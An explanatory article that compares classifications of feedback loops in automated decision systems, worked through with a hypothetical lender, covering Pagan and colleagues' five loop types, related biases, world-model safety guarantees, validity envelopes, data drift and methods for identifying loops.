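# Taxonomies of Feedback Loops in Automated Decision Systems

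## Decision pipelines, feedback and safety guarantees

An automated decision system takes in data about a person or situation and produces a decision, with little or no human work on the individual case. Banks use such systems to approve loans, colleges to rank applicants, police departments to choose where to patrol, and online platforms to pick what each user sees. Most of these systems rely on machine learning, in which developers fit a statistical model to past cases and apply it to new ones. This works well as long as the new cases resemble the old ones. But decisions also have effects. A rejected applicant may never apply again, a patrol records crimes that would otherwise go unrecorded, and a loan changes the borrower's finances. When such an effect changes the system's later input, the causal path from decision to input is called a feedback loop.

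Feedback loops differ in what the decision changes: who comes before the system next, what those people are like, what the system measures about them, how their cases turn out, or which records go into later models. Any of these changes can distort the data developers use to build or check a model, and can undermine an argument that the system is safe.

### A lender and its pipeline

A hypothetical lender makes one-year personal loans through its website. A model estimates each applicant's probability of repayment from information such as income, existing debts and credit score (a number that credit bureaus compute from a person's borrowing history). The lender grants the loan if the estimate is at least 0.9. A year later, it adds the loan's outcome to its data, and it periodically fits a new model to the enlarged dataset.

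*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases in Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes such systems as a pipeline of connected blocks. The paper's main symbols are listed below, with the lender's version of each.

| Symbol | Meaning | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| I | the population | every adult who could apply |
| s | the sampling function, which picks an individual i from I | whatever determines who applies, such as advertising or word of mouth |
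| θ | the person's real traits, so far as they matter to the decision | actual ability to keep up repayments |
| x | measured features, which a function r derives from θ | income, debts, credit score |
| ŷ | the prediction, which the fitted model f computes from x | estimated probability of repayment |
| d | the decision, which a rule h derives from ŷ | 1 for a loan, 0 for a refusal |
| y | the outcome, which a function t derives from θ | 1 for repayment, 0 for default |
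| (X, Y) | the dataset of past pairs of features and outcomes | the lender's loan files |

Suppose a nurse applies for a loan. The lender cannot observe θ, how well she would manage the payments. It has only x, which consists of her salary, one credit card and a middling credit score. The model returns 0.93, so the lender approves her (d = 1). A year later she has repaid (y = 1), and the lender adds the pair (x, y) to its files. If her card company had wrongly reported a late payment, the model might have returned 0.86 and the lender would have refused her, although her θ was the same.

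The basic pipeline is simplified in two ways. It derives y from θ alone, but a lender has no repayment to record for a person who gets no loan. The rule h can also be more complicated than a cut-off, for instance when a loan officer weighs other information or the lender takes account of a sensitive attribute such as race or gender, which Pagan and colleagues denote by a.

### Open and closed loops

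So far the chain runs one way, from the population to the decision. Pagan and colleagues take their vocabulary from dynamical systems theory, a branch of mathematics in which a system is a process that relates input signals to output signals, and a signal is any quantity that may vary over time. Systems connected in series, so that the output of one is the input of the next, form an open-loop system. Routing an output back into an earlier component makes the system closed-loop. A heater on a timer is open-loop, since it runs from six to eight regardless of the room's temperature. A heater with a thermostat is closed-loop, because its heat changes the temperature reading, which in turn determines whether the heater switches on or off.

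Feedback is not always a fault, as the thermostat shows. Pagan and colleagues find that loops in decision systems can perpetuate a bias, reinforce it or reduce it. But feedback reliably makes a system harder to predict. When blocks are connected in series, anyone who knows how each one behaves can work out the result by applying them in order. For a feedback connection, an exact derivation exists only in special cases, such as systems whose parts are all linear. In other cases, analysts usually have to use simulation.

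Dobbe, Dean and colleagues (2018) introduced this way of treating decision systems in *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making*. They started from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 distinction between bias that predates a computer system, bias that comes from technical choices, and "emergent" bias that appears only once people use the system. Dobbe and colleagues read emergent bias as a feedback phenomenon. In their model, a decision-maker acts on an environment, which returns observations. In predictive policing, the decision-maker is the police department and the environment is the city and its inhabitants. They also point out that two situations can have identical statistics at a given moment but call for opposite verdicts on fairness, so telling them apart requires a causal or dynamic model. The lender therefore cannot reliably detect a loop from a single snapshot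 of the loan files.

A system can change over time without feedback. Suppose that every quarter the lender buys a file of repayment records on other lenders' customers and refits its model to everything it has bought so far. Old records then continue to affect new decisions. But if the lender's own decisions don't affect the file, no path leads from d back to the input. Pagan and colleagues class this case as an open-loop system with memory, because the stored data (X, Y) evolve independently of the output. The lender's own loan files do depend on d, since a record enters them only when d = 1.

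A lender that uses purchased records avoids a feedback loop only if its decisions affect neither which records it receives nor what they contain. If people it turns away borrow elsewhere on worse terms and then default, its refusals indirectly change the purchased data, creating a loop. A recession that raises defaults everywhere also changes the data, but it is not feedback because the lender's decisions did not cause it.

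### Training data and evaluation data

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, also use a loan-approval model as their example. Their hypothetical team has 1,000 records. It fits candidate models to 600 of them (the training data), compares the models on another 100 (the validation set), and keeps the last 300 (the test set) to measure the model it picks. Evaluation data are records used to measure or calibrate a model, so they include both the test set and the validation set, even though Suresh and Guttag take the validation set from the training portion. The team holds back the test set because the model that wins on the validation set tends to look slightly better there than it really is.

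A fault in the training data makes the model worse, while a fault in the evaluation data misleads the lender about how good the model is. The second may be more dangerous, because nobody repairs a model that passes its tests. As Pagan and colleagues note, developers usually assign each new record to training or evaluation at random, so the same fault can appear in both sets. Testing on a random split can expose a model that has merely memorised its training records, but not a defect that all the records share.

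### Four kinds of bias

Suresh and Guttag use "bias" to mean a source of harm at a particular stage of a model's life cycle, and they distinguish seven types. Pagan and colleagues adopt these terms and connect feedback loops directly to four of the seven.

Representation bias occurs when the sample used to build a model under-represents part of the population, so that the model performs poorly for some of the people it is used on. If the lender has so far done business in cities, its files will contain few farmers, whose income may arrive once or twice a year, and the model will make poor predictions about them when they start to apply. Even perfect sampling does not fully solve the problem, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up about 5% of the records, which may be too few to fit a good model for that group.

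Historical bias can occur without any flaw in the data. For example, banks may have refused mortgages for decades to families in one district. Their children own less, so they have less to fall back on when they lose a job, and they default more often. Even if a lender measures all this correctly and samples the district fairly, its model will carry the old disadvantage forward.

Measurement bias arises when what a lender can record differs from what it wants to know. Creditworthiness is abstract, so lenders use credit scores as a proxy. A score based on card and mortgage payments but not rent will understate the reliability of a tenant who has paid on time for twenty years. Recorded outcomes are also proxies. A lender that records only whether a loan was repaid within twelve months can't distinguish someone who repays in the thirteenth month from someone who never does.

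Suresh and Guttag say evaluation bias occurs when a benchmark, a shared dataset on which developers compare models, doesn't represent the population on which the model will operate. Pagan and colleagues extend the definition to any sample that a developer uses for evaluation. The lender would introduce this bias if it tested its personal-loan model on a public file of small-business loans and reported the resulting error rate to its regulator. The choice of metric can make the problem worse by hiding errors in a small group. Suppose that 280 of the 300 test records come from city customers, for whom the model is wrong 10% of the time, and 20 come from farmers, for whom it is wrong half the time. The model makes 38 errors, or just under 13% overall, and from that figure alone the regulator couldn't tell that it does no better than a coin toss for farmers.

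These categories overlap, but distinguishing them is useful because the remedies differ. Suresh and Guttag give two hypothetical examples. In the first, a model misses heart attacks in women because its dataset includes too few women, and adding records of women who had heart attacks improves it. In the second, a hiring model rates women as unsuitable, and adding many more women to the data changes nothing because the labels are human ratings that discriminate by gender, and the new labels come from the same source. Similarly, adding thousands of tenants to the lender's files won't help while the score still ignores rent.

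### Guarantees relative to a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests alone cannot give enough confidence in AI systems whose failure would do serious harm. It proposes that such systems come with a quantitative guarantee built from three components.

The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that establishes, by proof or by a bound on a probability, whether the system meets the specification in the world the model describes. For the lender, the specification might require that the chance of more than 6% of a year's loans defaulting is at most 1%. The world model would describe who applies, how often people with given features repay, and how both vary with factors such as unemployment.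 The verifier would use the model to determine whether the lender's approval policy meets the specification.

In the formal version, a policy π chooses actions based on past observations. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification φ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, m), and the verifier computes or estimates φ(π, m). The guarantee holds if the result falls in a permitted range. Because φ depends on both the policy and the world model, the same approval policy can pass under one world model and fail under another.

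The world model returns a set of distributions rather than a single one, partly because people are hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it can specify a range of possible human behaviours and that the verifier can then check the specification against every one of them. The lender can allow for a default rate of anywhere from 3% to 8% in a certain group, instead of claiming that it will be 4%, and accept the stricter lending policy that this probably entails.

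Their definition also requires the world model to include all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err towards overstating them. A lender that fits its world model to last year's files gets a description of applicants as they were under last year's decisions. To meet the requirement, it must also model how its own lending will affect future applicants, their scores and their repayments, which means modelling its feedback loops, or at least those that affect defaults.

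One objection is that the world is too complicated to model well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. They add that a guarantee can allow for error in the model. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. With monthly steps and ε = 1%, that bound is about 89% over a year. The reply is fair, but it helps only with errors that somebody has thought to allow for. A feedback loop that nobody suspected will be missing from both the model and the estimate of ε.

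Guarantees that come from testing have the same weakness, and Dalrymple and colleagues give an example from driving. Suppose an autonomous car covers a million miles without its test driver having to step in. One might conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles in the same conditions, though even this is generous, since a car that averaged exactly one failure per million miles would pass such a test about 37% of the time. If human drivers then get used to autonomous cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the estimate may no longer hold, even though the software and the roads are unchanged. It assumed that other drivers would keep behaving as they did during the test, but the presence of the cars changed that behaviour.

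### The validity envelope

A guarantee's validity envelope is the set of conditions under which its assumptions hold, so that people can rely on its conclusion. The driving estimate's envelope includes the condition that other drivers behave roughly as they did during the test, whether or not anyone wrote that down.

Engineers of automated vehicles already use a similar idea, the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is specifically designed to function. These may include geography, time of day and type of road. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain that safety claims are conditional on this domain and cannot be assumed to hold outside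 it. They also distinguish the domain from the smaller region that a model has learned to handle. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain. The car may also misread a rare European sign, which is inside the domain, if the training images contained too few examples.

The validity envelope usually lies within the operational design domain and can be much smaller. Designers specify the domain in advance, mostly by describing the surroundings. A guarantee normally depends on the system staying inside that domain, but also on other assumptions, including some about how people respond to the system. If the drivers around a car become more aggressive, the car can leave its envelope while remaining in its domain, because the roads and weather haven't changed. A designer could partly close this gap by including other drivers' behaviour in the domain. *Road Vehicles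 — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, an international standard, allows this because it counts dynamic as well as static attributes among the domain's conditions.

An envelope is of little use unless someone checks whether the system is still inside it. For autonomous vehicles, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitors that test the world model's assumptions during operation and switch to a backup when an assumption fails. A backup is needed because switching off the controller of a moving car would itself be dangerous. A lender can step in more easily, by pausing automatic approvals and sending applications to loan officers. Its operational design domain might be "personal loans of up to 10,000 dollars to adults resident in one state", and it could stay within that domain for years. Its envelope would also include other conditions, for example that 10% to 20% of applicants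 have a score below 600, or that people with a given score default about as often as they did when the lender fitted the model. The lender's own decisions can change both of those figures.

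## Choosing a classification of feedback loops

Suppose the share of the lender's applicants with a score below 600 climbs to 25%, above the range in which its guarantee holds. People with poor scores may have heard that the lender is lenient and started to apply. Or the applicants may be the same people as before, with lower scores because many have since defaulted on loans from this lender. The lender's decisions caused the rise either way, but in the first case they changed who applies, and in the second they changed the applicants' scores. A useful classification distinguishes such cases. Researchers have proposed several classifications, which sort loops by very different properties.

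### Five loops, sorted by what the decision changes

Pagan and colleagues sort loops by the part of the pipeline that the decision changes, which gives five kinds.

In a sampling loop, decisions change which people the system handles next. If a voice assistant works badly for people with foreign accents, they stop using it, and its developer then receives recordings only from native speakers.

In an individual loop, decisions change people's real traits or behaviour (θ). A news site that keeps recommending one side of a political argument may shift its readers' opinions, and an unaffordable loan may leave a borrower less able to repay the next one.

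In a feature loop, decisions change the features x that the system measures about people, whether or not the people themselves change. For example, a borrower's credit score rises if she repays a loan and falls if she defaults, so approving her today affects the score the lender will see when she applies again.

In an outcome loop, the decision changes the result y that the model was meant to predict, and developers then use that result, for instance to fit the next model. A lender that charges risky applicants a higher interest rate makes their payments harder to meet and may cause some of the defaults it predicted.

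In a retraining loop, which Pagan and colleagues call the "ML model feedback loop", decisions determine which records later models are trained on. The lender's loan files are one example, and an employer's records are another, because they cover only the people it hires.

Several loops can run at once, and Pagan and colleagues note that lending can involve all five. They also connect each kind of loop to a bias. The last two columns of the table show the number of papers in which they found each loop, with and without strategic behaviour by the people affected.

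| Loop | What the decision changes | Bias it can affect | Papers, not strategic | Papers, strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | who comes next (s) | representation | 3 | 0 |
| Individual | real traits (θ) | historical | 2 | 6 |
| Feature | measured features (x) | measurement | 7 | 8 |
| Outcome | result (y) | measurement | 3 | 0 |
| Retraining | stored records (X, Y) | representation, and in a footnote evaluation | 5 | 1 |

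Sampling and retraining loops affect which part of the population the data represent. Individual loops can leave the data accurate, but the world the data describe is then partly the result of earlier unfair decisions. Feature and outcome loops affect the proxies x and y.

### Strategic reactions and collective action

Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial when people respond to earlier decisions by acting to improve their own chances. The word means only that these people and the decision-maker want different things, not that anyone acts with malice. If a college publishes its admission rule and applicants study harder, they become better prepared, which creates an adversarial individual loop. If they only practise for the entrance test, they create an adversarial feature loop. Loan applicants who open extra credit lines to raise their scores also create an adversarial feature loop,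 because this makes them no better able to repay.

The distinction matters when the lender tries to fix the problem, because strategic applicants will adapt to the fix. If the lender stops counting credit lines, they will look for something else that raises the estimate. A borrower whose score fell after a default isn't acting strategically, so a correction for that effect is more likely to last.

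People can also coordinate changes to their own data to steer a model that will later learn from it. This is called algorithmic collective action, and Pagan and colleagues class it as an adversarial retraining loop. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) reports an experiment with a recommendation model used by the music service Deezer. Baumann and a colleague retrained the model on Spotify playlists and tested what would happen if fans inserted an emerging artist's song at carefully chosen places in their own playlists. Groups that controlled less than 0.01% of the training data could get the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as the average song that appeared equally often in the data.

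Size alone is therefore a poor guide to a group's influence. Coordination also matters. *Sync or Sink* (Karan and Vincent, 2025) describes a collective that does worse than another half its size because its members' actions are four times as noisy. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds on what each of several groups can achieve when they all try to influence one classifier, even if each group knows only part of the others' plans.

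Collective action can take place after training. In *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026), a small group coordinates changes to the inputs it submits to a finished model, which can make the model more accurate and fairer without retraining. This is a feature loop because the group changes the inputs. The term "collective action" only describes who acts, so an analyst still has to work out which part of the pipeline the group changes. There is also no loop unless the group is responding to the system's decisions. A vandal who corrupts the training data for reasons unrelated to the lender's decisions may use the same technique without creating a loop.

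### How the authors checked the scheme

Pagan and colleagues started with four papers, then followed citations and ran keyword searches to collect 75 papers that mentioned both feedback and machine learning. They kept the 27 that investigated loops in decision systems, and were able to assign every loop described in them to one of the five kinds. This is a weaker test of the scheme than it sounds, because they refined it while reading the same papers.

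Some papers describe more than one loop, so the 27 papers account for 35 entries in the table. Fifteen of these are feature loops, three are sampling loops and three are outcome loops. These counts probably reflect what researchers find easy to study more than how common the loops are, since someone who has stopped applying leaves no record to analyse. The boundary between individual and feature loops is blurred. Of the six papers with an adversarial individual loop, four also appear under adversarial feature loops. Pagan and colleagues acknowledge that many authors write as if people's qualifications change when they mean that only the measurements change.

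An empty cell in the table is weak evidence that a loop doesn't exist. The first version of Pagan and colleagues' paper, from May 2023, listed 24 papers, only one of them on outcome loops and none on adversarial retraining loops. The version published that October added two papers on outcome loops and the paper that introduced algorithmic collective action. All three fit into the existing five kinds of loop, which counts in the scheme's favor.

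Examples for the two remaining gaps are easy to imagine. In an adversarial sampling loop, loan brokers might learn which profiles the lender accepts and send it only those. In an adversarial outcome loop, borrowers might learn that the lender forgives part of the debt of anyone it flags as likely to default, and stop paying in order to be flagged.

### Classifications that answer other questions

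*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google engineers, distinguishes direct from hidden loops. In a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data, roughly as in a retraining loop. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the world. For example, one system may choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them, and improving either changes what users click on in both. The two systems can belong to different companies, as when two investment firms' trading models react to each other's purchases.

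Our lender could be in the same position. The people it refuses apply to a competitor, whose model adapts to them, and the people the competitor then refuses come back to the lender. The five-way scheme would class this as a sampling loop, but the scheme's pipeline has only one decision-maker, so it wouldn't prompt an analyst to ask about the competitor. For direct loops, Sculley and colleagues suggest making some decisions at random or keeping some data free of the model's influence. A company can also find some hidden loops among its own systems by controlling which of them read a model's output, but it has no such control over a competitor.

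#### Reinforcing and balancing loops

In systems theory, a positive or reinforcing loop amplifies the effect of an input, and a negative or balancing loop dampens it. Other authors use "negative" to mean harmful. Pagan and colleagues cite a survey that uses the term for a loop in which imprisonment reduces people's access to finance, which leads to more crime. That loop is reinforcing, so it is positive in the systems-theory sense.

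A loop's sign isn't enough to tell whether the system is stable, meaning that it settles at an equilibrium instead of oscillating or growing without limit. Suppose an advertisement brings the lender 80 extra applicants in one month. Satisfied customers tell their friends, so each month's extra applicants bring in half as many the next month. The lender gets 40 more, then 20, then 10, and so on, for a total of about 160. This loop is reinforcing, since it doubles the advertisement's effect, but the system is stable because the number of extra applicants shrinks toward zero.

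Now suppose the lender tightens its rule after every surplus and loosens it after every shortfall, and applicants overreact. Each deviation causes an opposite one 1.5 times as large, so a surplus of 80 turns into a shortfall of 120, then a surplus of 180, then a shortfall of 270. The loop is unstable even though it pushes back against every deviation.

Positive feedback does not always make a system unstable. Pagan and colleagues write that it guarantees instability only in linear systems, but the word-of-mouth example is linear and still stable, because its loop is weak enough. As they point out, non-linear effects can also stabilise a reinforcing loop, for instance when a town runs out of people who want a loan, and the same system can reinforce under some conditions and balance under others. They therefore prefer to ask whether a system converges and whether the state it reaches is desirable.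 A stable state can be undesirable. In one of their simulations, a platform settles into a state in which one of two groups that started out about equal makes up only 9% of users.

#### Self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a synthesis of 84 works, distinguishes predictions that help to make themselves true from those that help to make themselves false. If a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors therefore withdraw treatment, the prediction may be self-fulfilling. If a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon be back in hospital, and follow-up care prevents this, the prediction is self-negating. Both effects can distort error rates, because a self-fulfilling mistake counts as a correct prediction and a warning that prevented a readmission counts as a false alarm.

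*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) defines these terms differently. A loop is self-fulfilling if a particular prediction makes similar cases more frequent, and self-defeating if it makes them rarer, whether or not the prediction was correct. Suppose the lender approves a fraudster, who then submits ten similar applications. The loop is self-fulfilling under this definition, even though the prediction that he would repay was false.

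#### Shifts in the data

Statisticians often start with how the data changes. In a covariate shift, the distribution of the features, P(x), changes, but the relationship between features and outcomes, P(y | x), stays the same. In a concept shift, P(y | x) changes. In Fybish and Susnjak's hospital examples, a triage system that alters which patients arrive causes a covariate shift, and follow-up care that prevents readmissions causes a concept shift.

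A feature loop can cause a concept shift without changing anyone's ability to repay. Suppose 90 of 100 applicants with a score of 650 repay, while applicants with a score of 600 repay 75% of the time. Forty people from the lower group open extra credit lines, which raises their scores to 650 but doesn't affect whether they repay. Thirty of them repay, so the repayment rate at 650 falls from 90% to 120 out of 140, or about 86%. A retraining loop doesn't require any shift in the population, since the applicants can stay the same while the lender accumulates records of the ones it approved.

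A shift in the data can also come from outside the system. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named the case in which deploying a model changes the distribution of the data it is judged on. They note that research on drifting data, by contrast, allows for any source of change. Pagan and colleagues treat performative prediction as an umbrella term because any of their five loops can produce the shift. Shifts usually have a mixture of causes, which *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) represents with a number α between 0, when the deployed model causes the entire shift, and 1, when outside factors do.

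*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) classifies shifts by the causal mechanism that changed. It represents the world as a graph in which each variable depends on its direct causes and random noise. The change may be in a variable with no causes in the graph, in the way one variable responds to others, in the mechanism that produces the outcome, in a common cause that distorts an observed association, or in the arrows that link causes to effects. The paper then proves which relationships still hold after some of these changes.

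Suppose income affects debts, income and debts both affect repayment, and nothing else connects the three. If the lender's loans change how much debt people on a given income carry, the repayment rate for that income may change. But the rate for a given combination of income and debts stays the same, so an estimate based on both is still good. This depends on the lender observing everything that matters. If job security also affects debts and repayment, and the lender can't see it, even the rate for a given combination of income and debts may change.

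The word "exogenous" can mislead because papers use it in different senses. Fybish and Susnjak use it for shifts that the model didn't cause. Barboza and colleagues use it for changes in variables that have no causes in the graph, such as income here. A lender whose own decisions attract poorer applicants would therefore cause a drift that is "exogenous" in Barboza and colleagues' sense.

#### Long-run errors, remedies and priorities

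In *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024) study how a model's errors change over many rounds of retraining. They mostly use "hidden feedback loop" to mean one system that learns from its own predictions, which is closer to what Sculley and colleagues call a direct loop. They write the process as fₜ₊₁ = Dₜ(fₜ), where fₜ is the distribution of the errors at step t and Dₜ stands for everything that happens in one round. In the simplest one-dimensional case, fₜ(x) = ψₜ f₀(ψₜ x), so the spread of the errors is the original spread divided by ψₜ. The errors shrink to zero if ψₜ grows without limit, and spread without limit if ψₜ falls to zero.

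They tested this with linear regression on two synthetic datasets of 2,000 records each, replacing recorded outcomes with values drawn at random around the model's predictions. The errors collapsed when they replaced every outcome with the exact prediction, grew when they replaced every outcome with widely scattered values, and hardly changed when they replaced only a tenth of the outcomes with moderately scattered values. A model whose errors collapse this way is only getting better at predicting outcomes that its own earlier predictions produced, though it would look like success on a dashboard. The experiments don't show how often this happens with real people.

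Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, classify remedies instead of loops. They screened 347 papers and kept 24 that tested a remedy over repeated model updates, either in simulation or with live users. They describe each study along six dimensions: the technique, the bias it targets, how the researchers tested it, whether they measured performance or fairness, the field of application and the model's task. Their review is useful for finding a remedy with some evidence behind it for a retraining loop in a recommender. All but two of the studies concern recommenders, and more than half measured only performance.

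Fybish and Susnjak restate the five loops and add a matrix for setting priorities. The matrix helps practitioners judge how strongly a model influences its surroundings and how serious the consequences would be, then choose a matching level of algorithmic or human intervention. However, they define a feedback loop as a change in the input for future training. A lender that never updated its model would have no loops by that definition, even if its decisions kept changing who applied.

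| Classification | What it sorts by | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Five loops | part of the pipeline that the decision changes | finding the assumption at risk |
| Direct or hidden | whether the path runs through another system | deciding whose systems to examine |
| Reinforcing or balancing | whether the loop amplifies or dampens a disturbance | anticipating the direction of change |
| Self-fulfilling or self-negating | whether a prediction helps to make itself true | interpreting a measured error rate |
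| Covariate or concept shift | which probability changed | choosing a statistical test |
| Causal drift types | which mechanism changed | finding relationships that still hold |
| Mathematical model of repeated learning | long-run spread of the errors | predicting whether errors shrink or grow |
| Recommender taxonomy | features of remedies and their tests | choosing a remedy |
| Strength and impact matrix | a model's influence and the stakes | deciding how much intervention a model needs |

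### Weak points of the five-way scheme

Pagan and colleagues claim that their classification is complete only for the examples they found in the literature. They also give a structural reason to expect broader completeness, which is that a decision can affect every block of the pipeline except the prediction step, which only applies f to new features. But none of their five loops covers changes to the decision rule h. For example, a lender with limited capital might approve many loans in spring and therefore raise its cut-off from 0.9 to 0.95 in summer. Its earlier decisions would then affect its later ones, even though the applicants, their features and the model stayed the same. Pagan and colleagues say their scheme is easy to extend, and a loop through the decision rule seems a good candidate for a sixth kind.

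Some of the blocks could also be split. Feature extraction includes both taking measurements and constructing features from them, and the retraining loop affects both training and evaluation data. Pagan and colleagues discuss both splits. They reasonably keep feature extraction whole because the studies they reviewed model only the effect on the finished features, and they keep the retraining loop whole because developers usually divide new records randomly between training and evaluation.

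That is less convincing, since a lender may well fit its model to older loans and test it on the most recent year's, so a change in approval policy would reach the test data first. Stoecker and colleagues do make the distinction. They say selective feedback amplifies representation bias when developers add it to the training data, and evaluation bias when they add it to the test set.

The link between loops and biases is looser than the table suggests. Pagan and colleagues argue for it qualitatively and illustrate it with one simulation per loop, so their work doesn't show how large an effect to expect in a real system. They say only that a loop "can affect" a bias, and in their simulation a feature loop eliminated a measurement bias. They acknowledge that their list of biases isn't exhaustive, because a loop can indirectly cause others.

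"Measurement bias" is an awkward label for outcome loops in particular. If a high interest rate pushes a borrower into default, the lender records the default correctly, but the default is a misleading measure of her ability to repay on ordinary terms. Whether the record is biased therefore depends on what the lender wants to predict.

### Which scheme suits a guarantee

The five-way scheme is still the best starting point for checking a safety guarantee. The world model behind the lender's guarantee consists of assumptions about who applies, what they can afford, how their features reflect this, how often they repay, and whether the records behind these estimates represent the people concerned. Each loop threatens a different one of these assumptions first, so a lender that has identified its loop knows which part of the guarantee to re-examine.

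The fall from 90% to 86% in the repayment rate at a score of 650 is a concept shift whether applicants have inflated their scores, the lender's own interest rates have caused defaults, or a recession has begun. But each cause requires a different repair to the guarantee. If applicants have inflated their scores, the lender has to allow for a score meaning less than it used to. If its interest rates have caused defaults, it can restrict the guarantee to loans below a certain rate. If a recession has begun, the guarantee needs a condition on unemployment, and there is no loop to model.

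The strongest competitor to the five-way scheme is the causal classification of Barboza and colleagues, which also identifies the mechanism that changed and adds proofs about what stays the same. But it doesn't distinguish changes caused by the system's own decisions from other changes. A guarantee depends on this distinction because it covers a particular approval policy, and if that policy causes the drift, a different policy will cause a different drift. It therefore makes sense to find the loop first and then use the causal analysis to work out which estimates remain valid despite it. For each loop, the lender should also check whether the path runs through another company's system, since that company can change its model without telling anyone.

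## Identifying the loops in a given system

Loops are easier to find by starting from the decision, working out what it changes, and then checking whether any of those changes feed back into the system. A rise in low-scoring applicants is a poor starting point because several different loops can cause it, and it can also occur without one.

### The procedure

The first step is to decide what counts as the system. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) draws the boundary around whatever the organisation controls. That includes the pipeline that turns raw records into features, the software that runs the model, and the business rules that turn predictions into decisions. Everything else is the environment, which generates the data and is affected by the decisions. In the lender's case, the website, the model, the 0.9 cut-off and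 the loan officers are inside the system, while applicants, credit bureaus and competitors are outside it.

Where an analyst draws the system's boundary affects what counts as feedback. Leest and colleagues give the example of a company that sends offers to customers who seem likely to leave. An outreach team decides whom to contact, and a promotions team uses a model to choose the offer. If the outreach team changes its policy, the model chooses offers for different customers. An analyst studying only the model would call this an outside change, while one studying the whole company would call it an effect of the company's own decisions. The second analyst would also find a loop if the offers then changed who was likely to leave.

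The analyst also has to choose a time span long enough for the system's effects to feed back into it. If the lender refits its model every January, a one-year loan granted in March 2026 has an outcome in March 2027 and first influences a model in January 2028. A six-month study would miss this effect. Sculley and colleagues warn that gradual loops are harder to detect, and that infrequent model updates can make loops gradual.

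Next, the analyst draws the pipeline as a causal graph, with an arrow from each quantity to whatever depends on it. Leest and colleagues use different symbols for data that the system computes, settings such as the model version, and facts about the world that the system can observe only through proxies. Arrows between the system and the world need particular care. For example, a loan approval changes a person's finances only if she accepts the loan, so the graph needs a step for acceptance between the approval and her finances.

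A search for loops should also include everyone who uses the model's output. Sculley and colleagues call systems that use it without anyone's knowledge "undeclared consumers", and note that these can create hidden loops. If the lender's marketing department quietly uses old repayment estimates to decide who gets advertisements, the model is already influencing who applies.

For each part of the graph, the analyst then asks whether it would have differed under another decision. A before-and-after comparison can't answer this, because a borrower's score may rise after a loan either because she repaid it or because an old missed payment dropped off her file. The answer also depends on which alternative the analyst considers, since a smaller loan might have had a different effect from a refusal. Some effects come from the lender's general policy rather than from a decision about the person affected.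 For example, someone may decide not to apply because the lender refused her neighbours.

A change closes a loop only if the system takes in the changed quantity again. Pagan and colleagues make this explicit for outcome loops. If a high interest rate causes a default but the lender never uses the record, there is no outcome loop, even though the borrower was harmed. Reuse includes retraining the model, but also other uses such as checking the current model against last year's default rate.

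Finally, the analyst records how long each loop takes and whom it affects. Pagan and colleagues note that sampling loops shift the data after a delay, whereas a decision in an outcome loop affects the result of the same case. A loop may affect a small group, such as borrowers who pay a higher rate, or it may affect people the lender has never dealt with.

### Telling similar loops apart

Sampling and individual loops both change the mix of traits among applicants. Suppose a lender gets 1,000 applicants a year, and the share with less than 300 dollars left each month after bills rises from 15% to 25%. Poorer people may have started applying, or the usual applicants may have become poorer. Finding out which happened requires following the same people over time.

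Say 600 people applied in both years, and 90 of them were short of money the first time. If the number is still 90 the second time, 160 of the 400 newcomers must be short, and the rise came from them. If the number has risen to 190, only 60 newcomers are short, and the rise came from changes in people's finances. Even then, a recession could have had the same effect, so the lender needs to compare these applicants with similar people about whom it decided differently. Repeat applicants are also unusual in needing money again, so the lender should try to follow everyone from the first year, including those who never came back.

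Individual and feature loops are harder to separate, because the lender sees people only through their features. To tell them apart, the lender needs a measure of the trait that its decision can change only by changing the trait itself. Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2019), in *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, used earnings in tax records as such a measure. US credit bureaus flag the report of anyone who files for bankruptcy, and remove the flag after seven years for one type of bankruptcy and ten years for another. Dobbie and colleagues compared the two groups around the seven-year mark to isolate the effect of removing the flag.

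When bankruptcy flags were removed, credit scores immediately rose by 9 points, from an average of 594. Taken at face value, this meant a fall of 3 percentage points in the probability of default, from 32%. But earnings barely moved, and the estimates ruled out a rise of more than 0.4% after three years. People whose flags had recently been removed were also 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card than people with similar past scores who had not filed for bankruptcy. Their scores had improved much more than their ability to repay. A lender could make the same kind of comparison to look for a feedback loop, although this case wasn't one, because the change came from a record-keeping rule and not from a lender's decision.

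Dobbie and colleagues found that removing the bankruptcy flag from people's credit reports raised their credit card balances by 781 dollars within three years, an increase of more than 40%. A change in the data recorded about a person can therefore lead to a real change in their finances.

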